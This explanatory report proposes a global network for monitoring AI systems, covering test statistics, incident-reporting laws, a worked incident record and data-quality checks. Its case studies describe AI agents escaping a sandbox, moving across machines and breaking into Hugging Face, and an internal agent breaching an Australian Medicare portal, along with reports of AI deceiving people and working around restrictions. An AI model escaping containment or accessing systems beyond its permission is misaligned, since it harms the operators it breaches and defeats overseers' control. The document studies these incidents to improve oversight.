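Suppose an assistant normally answers 90% of a node's questions correctly, and an update reduces this to 85%. The node wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall, which statisticians call 80% power. It also accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The number of prompts needed in each run is roughly:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 682

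The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The second bracket measures how much the two scores vary by chance, and 0.05 is the size of the fall. A slightly more exact formula gives 686, or about 690. Because the size of the fall is squared, detecting a fall half as large takes roughly four times as many prompts.

Many tests are much smaller. With 100 prompts, a node would detect the fall from 90% to 85% only about one time in five. The agent exercise had 156 tasks per language, and Seah and colleagues warn that a difference of two percentage points is only about three tasks. By the same formula, if an agent passed 46% of the tasks, its score would have to fall by about 15 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

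The 690 prompts also have to be independent, so that the result on one doesn't help predict the result on another. The BBC and EBU study had about 680 graded answers for each assistant, but they came from only 30 questions, asked by many broadcasters. An assistant that gets a question about tariffs wrong in Norwegian is more likely to get it wrong in Portuguese too. Even if the correlation between answers to the same question were only 0.1, where 1 means they always agree, the 680 answers would carry about as much information as 215 independent ones.

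Using the same prompts in both runs can reduce the number needed, since each prompt's two results can be compared directly. If 9% of answers changed from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right, again a net fall of five points, about 400 prompts would be enough. The node would still have to replace some prompts occasionally to limit leaks, so this saving might not be available in every run.

### Too many alarms

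Thirty nodes each running 20 tests a week would make 600 comparisons a week. If each comparison had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the network would get about 30 false alarms a week even if no AI system had changed. Staff who investigated them all would soon stop taking alarms seriously. Participants in workshops run by Rao and colleagues saw a need for "deviation thresholds," the size of change that should prompt a review, but no agreed values exist.

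The network could require stronger evidence before flagging a difference. Dividing 5% by the week's 600 comparisons gives a threshold of about 0.008% for each, which would keep the chance of any false alarm that week to 5% or less. But each run would then need about 2,000 prompts instead of 690 to keep 80% power.

A cheaper way to reduce false alarms is to repeat any test that sets off an alarm, using fresh prompts. If the second run also has a 5% false-alarm rate, the 30 weekly false alarms fall to one or two. But more real changes will be missed, because a drop with an 80% chance of being detected in each run has only a 64% chance of being detected in both.

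### Telling an update from a local fault

The network can also check whether nodes agree, which a single tester cannot do. When nothing has changed, one or two of the 30 nodes will raise a false alarm on each test. If their errors are independent, the chance that six or more raise one on the same test in the same week is about 0.3%. Across 20 tests, that would happen roughly once every 15 weeks. After a real worldwide fall from 90% to 85%, about 24 of the 30 nodes would raise the alarm, provided each had run 690 prompts.

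The nodes could also pool their results. If each ran 23 different questions, the combined 690 would be enough to detect a worldwide fall that no single node could detect, but 23 questions would be far too few to find a fault in one country. A sensible compromise is to run a small shared test every week and a full test wherever something looks wrong. France's institute similarly recommends starting with light testing to see whether there is anything to pursue.

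The pattern of falling scores suggests where to look first:

| Where scores fall | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| One product, at most nodes | An update to the product or its model | Repeat the test and read the replies |
| Several products built on one model | A change to that model | Test the model directly |
| One language, in several countries | An update that affected that language, or a bad translation | Ask a second translator, then retest |
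| One product, in one country | Local settings, filters or servers | Ask a neighbouring node to run the same prompts |
| All products, at one node | The node's own graders or equipment | Have another node grade the same replies |
| All products, at all nodes | A faulty question or answer key | Review the test |

The last row matters because nodes that share a test also share its mistakes. In late May 2025, several assistants in the BBC and EBU study still named Francis as the current pope, though he had died in April. A network with an outdated answer key would have marked the correct answers wrong in every country at once, and the agreement between nodes would have made the false result look convincing.

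As a safeguard, each node can keep a copy of an open-weight model on its own computer and give it every test, with the same settings each time. The copy doesn't change, so a clear shift in its score points to a problem with the questions, the translation or the grading.

A gradual update can also be mistaken for a local fault. Companies often release updates in stages, so scores might fall in Brazil on Monday and in Japan the following week, and for the first few days the problem would seem confined to Brazil. Frequent, short checks for unannounced changes would help, because they could detect the new model arriving in one country after another before the nodes finished their longer tests.

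## Collecting reports of real failures

Scheduled tests miss failures that nobody thought to test for, so nodes also need incident reports from the people and organisations that encounter them. Weather services can collect reports more easily because spotters aren't blamed for the weather they report. A company that reports an AI failure may be sued, and a hospital may be admitting its own mistake. Medicine and aviation are better models for this step, since both had to find ways to get people to report failures that might be someone's fault.

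*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries, counts both actual harm and near misses (failures that could have caused harm but did not) as incidents. Experts had not agreed on a common definition of an incident by July 2025, and existing AI reporting channels define it differently.

### Databases built from news and public posts

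The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The monitor uses software to search the news for stories about AI systems that caused harm or could have, rather than relying on people to file reports, so it includes only events the press has covered. Anyone can browse the results by country, industry or type of harm.

The OECD still labels the monitor a beta version. According to the monitor's website, AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The drop in share is weak evidence about safety, since the number of articles about AI doesn't measure how much people use it.

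The AI Incident Database relies more on people. Anyone can submit an incident, usually with a link to a news story, and editors check it and group reports of the same event. The AI Incident Database attributes aviation's safety record to the systematic study of past accidents, and argues that AI companies repeat the same mistakes because they have no similar shared record. The database passed 1,000 incidents in 2025. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 new incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025.

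The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort entries from the AI Incident Database by type of risk and severity of harm. It collects no reports of its own, so it has the same gaps as the database.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs an observatory that searches the social network X for users' accounts of AI systems deceiving people, ignoring instructions or working around restrictions. It found nearly 700 cases between October 2025 and March 2026, and the monthly number rose about fivefold over that period. Some of that rise probably reflects growing use of AI agents, and perhaps people posting about them more often.

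Public posts can reveal a failure within hours, and they include near misses that no newspaper would print. But a user can fake a screenshot or leave out the instructions that led to the behaviour, and researchers can rarely check the company's logs. People who post about AI agents are also unlikely to be typical users. A nurse in Nairobi whose AI assistant suggests a wrong dose will probably correct it and carry on working without posting about it.

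### What the law requires

Some developers have a legal duty to report. These are the main laws written for the most capable AI models:

| Law | Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | Serious incidents, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; a code of practice sets 2 to 15 days | The EU's AI Office and sometimes national authorities |
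| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | A new state office |

The EU's deadlines depend on the type of harm. Developers that sign the code of practice have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The AI Act also contains reporting duties for makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but the EU has moved to postpone most of its rules for such systems until late 2027 or later.

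California's threshold for reporting is high. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists three triggers: tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a loss of control that causes death or injury. A bill analysis by the California State Assembly defines a catastrophic risk as one that would kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. A fourth trigger covers models that deceive their developers to get around safety controls, unless the deception occurs during an evaluation designed to provoke it.

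Members of the public can also report to California's emergency office. The office must send the legislature and governor a summary each year, starting in 2027, but under the text of the law on CounselStack, a legal database, it must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or cybersecurity. Neither California nor the EU publishes the individual reports, so outsiders can't tell how many there have been.

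Some other laws, such as the US crash-reporting rules for self-driving cars, also cover AI failures. In the US, makers of medical devices must report deaths and serious injuries, whether or not the device uses AI. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. None of these rules would normally cover a chatbot that gives a family bad legal advice.

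Developers also share some information with each other. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that covers vulnerabilities, unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. It is unclear how much the companies have used the agreement, and hospitals and national observers have no access to the information shared under it.

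### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, discovered an intruder in its systems. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Hugging Face shut the attack down and made it public on 16 July. Days later, OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

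OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they found a flaw in an internal service that fetched software, moved from machine to machine until they reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to look for information about the test.

A California emergency official said at a state hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below the law's definition of a catastrophe. The clause on deceptive models didn't apply either, because the models were being evaluated. The emergency office later said that the law was never meant to "make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable."

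That is a reasonable position for an office that deals with emergencies, but it leaves nobody in California responsible for collecting the warnings that precede them. Mission Local notes that the law also did not cover incidents at Anthropic and Meta that became public afterwards, or one in May in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website. The chair of the Assembly's privacy committee told the hearing it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

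OpenAI did notify EU authorities. But even the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share the lessons, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by the research organisation GovAI. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, did investigate, but only because OpenAI allowed it. Their work covered 18 days from late June, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded.

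The agents in this case weren't deployed systems, so a network that accepted reports only about products on sale would also have missed the attack. A network would do better to accept reports from anyone harmed by an AI system at any stage of development. Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI did, and could have sent the first report to a node before anyone knew which company's models were responsible.

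### The Medicare breach

In Australia the victim knew nothing until the developer wrote to it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages that the government released in November:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent researching medical spending breaks into a Medicare statistics portal | 0 |
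| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a security flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |

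The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It had first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another government body. At Services Australia it retrieved both public and non-public data, though OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records.

More than half of the delay, 54 days, came before OpenAI had recorded the breach. The company found it by going back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs." A deadline that starts at discovery, as California's does, would not have shortened that period. To shorten it, a law would have to require developers to search their logs regularly.

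The next 29 days of delay are easier to prevent. OpenAI knew what had happened, and a 15-day deadline would have required a report by 27 August at the latest. California's own law would not have applied, because nobody was hurt. When the email came, it went to an address for security tips from the public, where it sat unread for about a day and a half.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose the incident (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). His own department's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* (PM&C) called both the timing and the method of disclosure "inadequate." It also criticised the government's response. The government's procedures worked well for attacks by malicious hackers, but officials weren't sure whether this incident was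 something new, so the wider questions reached the rest of government late.

The review recommended that the government consider compulsory AI safety reporting with fixed deadlines. Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations in November, but the review itself creates no new duty (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026). According to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, the government has since announced a regulator and a requirement for developers to report incidents. It plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

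A node would have given OpenAI an obvious place to send its report, with staff who knew what a runaway agent was and whom to call. That might have saved Australia much of the last nine days. It would not have shortened the first 83 days unless OpenAI had been willing, or required, to report sooner.

### Seven proposed changes

GovAI's brief sets out seven ways to fix the laws in the EU and the US states. The two breaches help to explain most of them:

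1. **Include near misses.** Developers would have to report some failures even when nobody was hurt.
2. **Cover training, evaluation and internal use.** Both breaches involved agents that OpenAI had not released.
3. **Require independent investigations** of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Investigators would no longer depend on a company's permission.
4. **Make agents easier to trace.** Hugging Face could see that something automated was attacking it, but not whose agents they were.
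5. **Specify what data developers must keep.** A company can't reconstruct an incident months later if it has deleted the logs.
6. **Try out safe harbors,** which would give companies some legal protection in return for early and candid reports.
7. **Make developers plan repairs,** check that they carry them out, and pass the lessons on to the rest of the industry.

The first change would help most with early warning, but it needs a limit on which incidents are reported individually. An AI agent may try something it shouldn't thousands of times a day and fail every time. If each attempt counted as a near miss, the important cases would be hard to find among the trivial ones. A regulator could ask for individual reports only when an agent got past a safeguard or reached somebody else's system, and for monthly totals of the other attempts.

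The seventh matters most to the network, since no one else can learn from a report that stays in one regulator's files. But GovAI's proposals mainly concern developers. A node wouldn't learn through them about the clinic whose assistant confused a child's dose with an adult's, because the developer would probably never hear about the mistake.

### Singapore's proposed pilot

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, has proposed collecting reports from users as well. He spoke on 28 October 2026 at an online meeting of leaders from 22 countries and the European Commission, hosted by Norway and Finland. According to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), he argued that governments get their knowledge of frontier models' safety from the developers. Businesses, public agencies and other users also encounter serious failures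 and near misses, many of which fall outside existing reporting rules.

Wong suggested that interested countries first agree on categories of incident and what each report should contain. They could then test secure ways of collecting and exchanging reports, and see what went wrong before deciding on anything larger. Taking part would be voluntary, and countries could withhold information for security or commercial reasons.

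This is close to what a node would do with incident reports, and a small group could start without a treaty. The pilot hadn't started when the meeting ended. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) notes that Finland and Norway promised further talks among experts but gave no timetable. The article does not mention anyone accepting the pilot.

The proposal also leaves open why users would report failures. A bank whose AI assistant misleads customers has reasons not to report it, and the customers may not know that the assistant was wrong. Wong compared his idea to aviation, where reporting is part of a pilot's job, but most AI users are not in the habit of reporting.

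### How countries pool reports on medicines

In medicine, national centres already collect reports of harm and combine them worldwide through the World Health Organization's Programme for International Drug Monitoring. The programme grew out of the thalidomide disaster of the late 1950s and early 1960s, when doctors in dozens of countries gave pregnant women the drug for morning sickness and it caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies. Ten countries began pooling reports of suspected side effects in 1968, and more than 150 now take part.

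A patient, doctor or pharmacist who suspects that a medicine has done harm can report it to the national centre or the manufacturer without having to prove the connection. A valid report needs only an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected medicine and a suspected reaction. The national centre checks the report and sends it, without the patient's name, to VigiBase, a database of more than 40 million reports that the Uppsala Monitoring Centre runs in Sweden.

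Staff in Uppsala look for medicines and reactions that appear together more often than expected. Specialists read the individual reports and, if the link looks plausible, alert the national centres. Each country then decides whether to warn doctors, change the label or withdraw the medicine.

The Uppsala centre usually doesn't know how many people have taken a medicine, so it compares reports with other reports. The same method could work for AI. Suppose nodes have pooled 10,000 incident reports, of which 500 concern one assistant and 200 concern wrong doses. If the two were unrelated, the number of reports about wrong doses from that assistant should be about:

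500 × 200 ÷ 10,000 = 10

If there are actually 30, someone should look into it. The Uppsala centre expresses the difference as an "information component," which adds a half to each number so that very small counts don't produce extreme results:

log₂((30 + 0.5) ÷ (10 + 0.5)) ≈ 1.5

A value of zero means the combination appears exactly as often as expected. Staff check that a positive value is larger than chance would easily explain before treating it as a possible signal.

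The value may be high only because hospitals use this assistant more than any other, which leads to more reports about doses. The calculation also can't show how often the failure happens, because most people never report it. In 2006, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of drug side effects and found that a median of 94% went unreported.

AI nodes could copy the low standard of proof, the national centres and the central search for patterns used in drug safety reporting, but they would have more trouble identifying the product. Unlike a tablet from a given batch, an assistant may have changed by the time anyone reads the report, so the reporter would need to record at least the date and save the conversation. Manufacturers also have a strong reason to cooperate with drug regulators, who control whether they may sell their products, but few governments have that power over a chatbot.

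### Compulsory or confidential?

A large advantage of compulsory reporting is that companies can't choose which failures to reveal. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed models escaping from their controls, and that other developers' silence didn't show that their models had never escaped. In September OpenAI began regularly publishing cases of misbehaving models, starting with six. By mid-October, Fortune counted 19. A rival that has published none may have safer models, or it may not have looked for failures. As long as disclosure is voluntary, the more open company will appear more dangerous.

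Deadlines also help other countries that use the same model, and Australia's experience suggests that goodwill alone won't produce a prompt warning.

But mandatory reporting covers only the events the law describes. California set its threshold so high that its first major test case fell below it. A much lower threshold could overwhelm the emergency office with trivial reports. Companies that fear penalties may also ask their lawyers to write as little as the law allows, and a regulator can't punish a missing report unless it learns of the incident some other way.

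Aviation runs a confidential reporting system alongside compulsory accident reports. Since 1976, NASA has collected more than two million accounts of mistakes and near misses from American pilots, air traffic controllers and others. The Federal Aviation Administration pays for the system but doesn't run it, because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing the reports. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule can usually avoid a penalty by reporting it within ten days, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident.

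An AI equivalent would let an engineer describe a near miss without exposing colleagues, or a nurse describe one without exposing the hospital. But if staff at one company report more than staff at another, they may just trust the system more. Removing identifying details protects the reporter, but may also remove the product's name, which other nodes need. The node should therefore remove the hospital's name and keep the model's name and version.

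Companies face larger risks than individual pilots do, and may want stronger incentives to report. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting them from legal liability that arises from taking part. For a voluntary scheme, it suggests that developers pay a deposit when they join and get it back in stages if they report in good faith. But a company could report a serious failure mainly to escape the consequences. Under a narrower protection based on NASA's rules, regulators couldn't use the report itself against the company but could still investigate the incident and use whatever else they find.

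*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) recommends combining compulsory, voluntary and public reporting. Evidence from medicine and aviation supports this approach. Drug manufacturers must report serious reactions, while doctors and patients in many countries can choose whether to report them. For AI, developers and large users such as hospitals and banks should have to report serious harm to a regulator by a fixed deadline, including harm caused by models they haven't released. Nodes should accept all other reports from anyone, in confidence.

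The node and the regulator would then need to stay separate, as NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration do. A nurse who suspects the node will pass her name to the regulator probably won't report to it. The regulator should still send the node each compulsory report, with trade secrets removed, because other countries need to know which model failed and how. In a country that can afford only one office, a neighbouring country's node or a university could take the confidential reports instead.

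## Writing observations in one format and checking their quality

People at a Brazilian node can use a test score or incident report from a Kenyan node only if they know exactly what the Kenyan node observed and how. Weather services solved the same problem with rules for placing instruments, an identifier for every station, a public register and common message formats.

### What makes two thermometers comparable

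A thermometer beside a car park usually reads warmer than one in a nearby field. The WMO and the International Organization for Standardization therefore share a scale for rating how well an instrument's site represents the area around it. For class 1, the most representative, the WMO requires a thermometer to stand on flat, open ground with natural vegetation less than 10 centimetres high. Buildings, concrete and car parks must be more than 100 metres away.

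WMO's *Siting Classification* warns against treating its classes as a ranking, since a station with a higher class number may have a good reason for its position, such as measuring conditions on a mountain or a farm. Researchers use the number to see quickly which stations to look into before relying on their data. Assessors need training to apply the scale consistently, and France's weather service typically spends two hours on each station.

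Station identifiers used to have five digits, and many countries used up their allotted numbers and couldn't register any more stations. WMO's *WIGOS Station Identifiers* describes the longer, four-part identifiers that members must now use. WIGOS, the WMO Integrated Global Observing System, is the framework that joins the various networks. A station that moves a few metres normally keeps its identifier, but WMO treats one that moves to the opposite side of a mountain as a new station.

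The identifier leads to an entry in OSCAR/Surface, the official register of stations and their instruments. According to FNMOC (2019), the US Navy's weather modelling centre, a WMO standard sets out which details of an observation are compulsory and which are optional.

Message formats are also strict. Weather services are moving from old text codes to a binary format called BUFR, and ECMWF hosts a web tool that tracks the change station by station. WMO (2026) has drafted a format for alerts about the data exchange itself, such as a warning that a national centre has sent nothing for six hours. Each alert must include its sender, its subject, the time in UTC and one of five severity levels. Software can check every message against these rules.

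### How forecasting centres check the readings

A reading in the correct format can still be wrong. Observers misread instruments or type the wrong digit, sensors fail, and software garbles data during transmission.

Since March 2020 the WMO has run a near-real-time check called the WIGOS Data Quality Monitoring System. Four forecasting centres supply the results: ECMWF and the national centres of Germany, Japan and the United States. They first count the reports that have arrived. *Introduction to WIGOS Data Quality Monitoring System (WDQMS) concept and functions* (Nunes, 2023) gives the bands shown on the system's maps. A station is normal if at least 80% of the expected reports arrive. If some arrive but fewer than 30%, it falls into the lowest band for stations that are still reporting.

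The centres then compare each reading with what their own model expected at that place and time. This prior estimate, which meteorologists call the background, is what the centre believed before the new observation arrived. The calculation is a subtraction:

departure = observed value − expected value

If a centre expects a pressure of 822 hectopascals (hPa) and the station reports 829, the departure is 7 hPa. The public map shows stations within 1 hPa of the expected value in green, those between 1 and 5 hPa away in yellow, and those further away in orange. WMO's *Performance targets of surface land stations* counts a departure of more than 10 hPa as a gross error, and flags a station when more than 15% of its pressure readings in a month are gross errors.

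A WMO training course, WMO's *How to evaluate the data accuracy performance of surface land stations*, works through the problems of one station, Sumbawanga in Tanzania, in August 2019:

- **An impossible value.** The station sent two messages for the same hour, one giving a pressure of 823 hPa and the other 228, which is far too low for anywhere on the ground. The American centre appears to have used the second message, and its departures were enormous. Those of the other centres were much smaller.
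- **A probable typing error.** Three days later the station reported 891.6 hPa at 15:00 UTC, although its other readings that day were between 820 and 822. Changing one digit would give 821.6.
- **A constant error.** The station's pressure was about 10 hPa out all the time, at every centre. The register put the barometer at 1,923 metres above sea level, while other sources put the station at 1,856. Pressure falls with height, so a 67-metre mistake would account for roughly 6 or 7 hPa of the difference.

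The constant error is the most instructive for AI because the barometer may have been working perfectly. The fault was probably in the metadata, so reading the instrument more carefully would not have fixed it.

A large gap between an observed temperature and the forecast sometimes comes from an error in the forecasting model. Models often misjudge temperatures in mountain areas in winter, so a large gap there is weak evidence of a faulty thermometer. For balloon stations, WMO's *Technical Guidelines for Regional WIGOS Centres* count a problem as real only if it appears in most of the centres' daily reports. A regional centre then contacts the country concerned and follows the problem until somebody resolves it.

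### What the OECD asks for

AI has no equivalent of this system, but it does have a proposed format for incident reports. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) starts from four existing schemes: the OECD's method of classifying AI systems, its portal for product recalls, its news-based incident monitor and the AI Incident Database. Together these contained 88 criteria for describing a system, an incident or a faulty product, but only ten appeared in at least three of the schemes.

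That overlap is small partly because two of the schemes weren't designed for AI incidents, but the two that were also differ from each other. The OECD's monitor has 27 criteria, and its severity scale deals mostly with physical harm. The AI Incident Database uses two taxonomies. One, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), has 70 criteria, mainly about the harm and who suffered it. The other has 18 and covers the system's goal, the technology behind it and the cause of the failure. A researcher combining the databases has to translate between all of these schemes, and some details will exist in only one of them.

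The OECD's framework keeps the ten shared criteria and adds 19 others. Seven of the 29 are mandatory:

1. A title
2. A description of the incident
3. How the AI system was related to it, for example as the direct cause or a contributing factor
4. Who is submitting the report
5. Supporting material
6. Severity, on a scale that runs from "hazard" to "disaster"
7. The type of harm, such as physical, psychological or economic

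The date, the country, and the AI system's name and version are all optional. There is no field for the language of the conversation, the settings or the exposure. The closest field to exposure is "breadth of deployment," which distinguishes a pilot project from use across several countries but doesn't record a number.

A short mandatory list makes sense for a form that anyone can fill in. A patient won't know which model version answered a question, so requiring it would lose the report. Perset and colleagues expect some authorities to make more of the criteria mandatory. A network of nodes should do so, because trained staff can find out much of what the patient doesn't know. Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, similarly begin with standard contents for mandatory reports and want voluntary and public reports to draw on the same list.

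### One complete record

Suppose the clinic whose assistant confused a child's dose with an adult's reports it to the Kenyan node. The product, called Mshauri here, is invented, as are all the details. After some checking, the node might send this record to the hub, the centre that combines the network's data:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record number | KE-2026-01873 |
| Product | Mshauri for clinics, app version 4.2 |
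| Model and version | Model K, version of 14 November 2026, confirmed from the operator's logs |
| Settings | Default settings, web search off, new conversation |
| Surrounding software | The operator's instructions to the model, and a tool that searches a drug handbook |
| Language | Swahili, with the drug's name in English |
| Place | A clinic in Kisumu, Kenya |
| Date and time | 18 November 2026, 07:40 UTC |
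| What happened | A nurse asked for a paracetamol dose for a child weighing 10 kg. The assistant gave an adult dose of 1,000 mg. The clinic's chart gives 150 mg. |
| Harm | None, because the nurse checked the chart; possible physical harm |
| OECD severity | Serious hazard |
| Evidence | Saved conversation and a photograph of the chart; the mistake recurred in 7 of 20 repeat attempts |
| Exposure | 60,000 conversations about children's doses in November, 30,000 of them with this version; operator's figures |
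| Confidence | Reporter: certain of what the assistant wrote. Node: high that the fault is real, low about its cause |

The node cannot tell whether the model made the mistake itself or the search tool gave it the adult page of the handbook. The entry on surrounding software lists the tool, so another node could ask the model the same question without it. A correct answer would make the handbook search the more likely cause.

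Fields such as language, country and severity should use fixed codes, so that a computer can find every Swahili record without having to match different spellings. The description can be in ordinary words. Staff should enter "unknown" when they look for a detail and can't find it, because an empty field might mean that nobody looked. They should also record how they know the AI system's version, since confirmation from an operator's logs is much stronger evidence than a guess based on the date.

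Scheduled tests need a similar record, plus the question set, the grader and the number of attempts. They could also have something like a siting class. Class 1 might mean that the node used the product as a local customer would, class 2 that it reached the same product from abroad, and class 3 that it tested the bare model through the developer's interface. As with weather stations, the classes shouldn't be treated as a ranking, because a class 3 test is a poor guide to what a Kenyan nurse sees but the best way to tell whether the model itself has changed.

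### What a missing version or exposure costs

Suppose the network receives 4 reports of wrong children's doses from Mshauri in October and 24 in November. The product handled 20,000 conversations about children's doses in October and 60,000 in November. The operator switched to the new version of the model halfway through November, after 30,000 of that month's conversations. The old version accounts for 6 of November's reports and the new one for 18.

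| What the records contain | What the hub can conclude |
|---|---|
| Neither version nor exposure | Reports rose sixfold. Nobody can say whether the product got worse. |
| Exposure only | The rate doubled, from 2 to 4 per 10,000 conversations, but the cause is unclear. |
| Version only | Most of November's reports involve the new version, which may be worse or may just have had more use. |
| Both | The old version's rate stayed at 2 per 10,000, while the new version's was 6. The update is the main suspect. |

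Only the last row gives the operator a good reason to go back to the old version while it investigates. If the two versions were equally prone to the mistake, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

These are still rates of reported failures, and a newspaper story about the new version could have prompted more nurses to report. The record therefore needs both the date of the failure and the date the node received the report, so that analysts can look for a burst of late reports after publicity.

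If reports included only the OECD's seven mandatory criteria, the hub would be in the situation described in the first row of the table. It might not even be able to sort the reports by month.

### Checks at the hub

The hub should first check whether the data has arrived. This is easy for scheduled tests, because the hub knows how many each node was due to run. Incident reports have no expected number, so silence from a node could mean that there were no incidents or that nobody was taking reports. Nodes should therefore send a message even when they have nothing to report. *Monitoring the Global Basic Observation Network*, by Prates, Pröscholdt and colleagues, explains that the WMO's checks on its basic network also started this way. In 2023 they covered only whether reports arrived, and quality checks were planned for later.

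Software can catch impossible values, such as a score above 100%, a failure dated next year, more failures than conversations, or a model version released after the incident. The hub should return such a record to the node and keep the original, in case the odd value turns out to be a clue.

**Duplicates.** A nurse, her clinic and a newspaper may all report the same wrong dose. Software can pick out records that match on product, date and place, and a person can decide whether they describe one event. If they do, the hub should link them and count the event once. If two clinics meet the same fault on the same day, those are separate events, even if the assistant's replies are identical. When a node corrects a record, the new record should include the old one's number. Otherwise the hub may use the wrong version, as the American centre seems to have done with Sumbawanga's two messages.

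**Departures from neighbouring nodes.** The hub has no physical model to tell it what score to expect, but it can make a rough prior estimate from a node's last score and the change at its neighbours. Suppose the Kenyan node's Swahili score falls from 96 to 81 on a 100-question test. Over the same month the Tanzanian node's score falls by one point and the Ugandan node's by two, an average of 1.5. The hub would have expected about 94.5 from Kenya, so the departure is:

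81 − 94.5 = −13.5

The score may be correct, because finding local faults is one of the reasons to have a network. The hub should flag it and ask questions before anyone excludes it from the combined results. The pattern of departures over several months helps to show where to look, much as it does at a weather station:

| Pattern | Likely cause at a weather station | Possible cause at an AI node |
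|---|---|---|
| One wild value | A misread instrument or a typing error | Someone entered 18 instead of 81 |
| The same gap every month | A wrong height in the register | The node tests the paid version of a product but registered the free one |
| A gap that keeps growing | A drifting sensor | Graders who are gradually becoming stricter |

If 30 nodes each run 20 tests a week, repeating a random 5% would add 30 tests a week, or one per node. A different node should run each repeat and grade the replies without seeing the first result. Nodes should also try to reproduce reported incidents, but a failure that doesn't recur may still have happened. If an assistant makes a mistake in one conversation out of 100, a node that tries 20 times has an 82% chance of never seeing it.

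**Agreement between coders.** People also have to classify incidents the same way, and simple agreement can look better than it is. Suppose two coders in different countries each read the same 100 reports and each mark 10 as serious. They choose the same 5 reports and differ on the rest, so they agree on 90 of the 100. But because serious incidents are uncommon, two people marking 10 reports each at random would agree on about 82. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa allows for this:

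(0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A score of 0.44 is weak for a label that might trigger an international warning. The coders agreed on only a third of the 15 reports that either of them called serious. The hub should regularly send the same sample of reports to coders in several countries, then discuss the disagreements and rewrite unclear definitions. Rao and colleagues found that the common vocabulary for monitoring AI is still at an early stage, so coders would probably disagree often in the first rounds.

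### Keeping a long series usable

A new thermometer may read half a degree warmer than the one it replaces. If nobody allows for the difference, the record will appear to show a sudden change in the climate. WMO's *Managing changes* explains that running the old and new instruments side by side shows how to convert one set of readings into the other. The Global Climate Observing System, an international programme that the WMO co-sponsors, includes such an overlap among the monitoring principles in its *About Essential Climate Variables*.

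An AI series can break in three places, because the test, the grader and the model all change.

Running the old and new questions side by side for a few months works in the same way. Suppose three assistants score 92, 85 and 78 on the old questions and 84, 77 and 70 on the new ones. The new test is eight points harder for all three, so analysts can add eight points to new scores when they compare them with old ones. But if two assistants score 98 and 97 on the old test and 80 and 65 on the new one, no simple conversion will work, because the old questions had become too easy to tell the assistants apart. The network should then start a new series and mark the break clearly.

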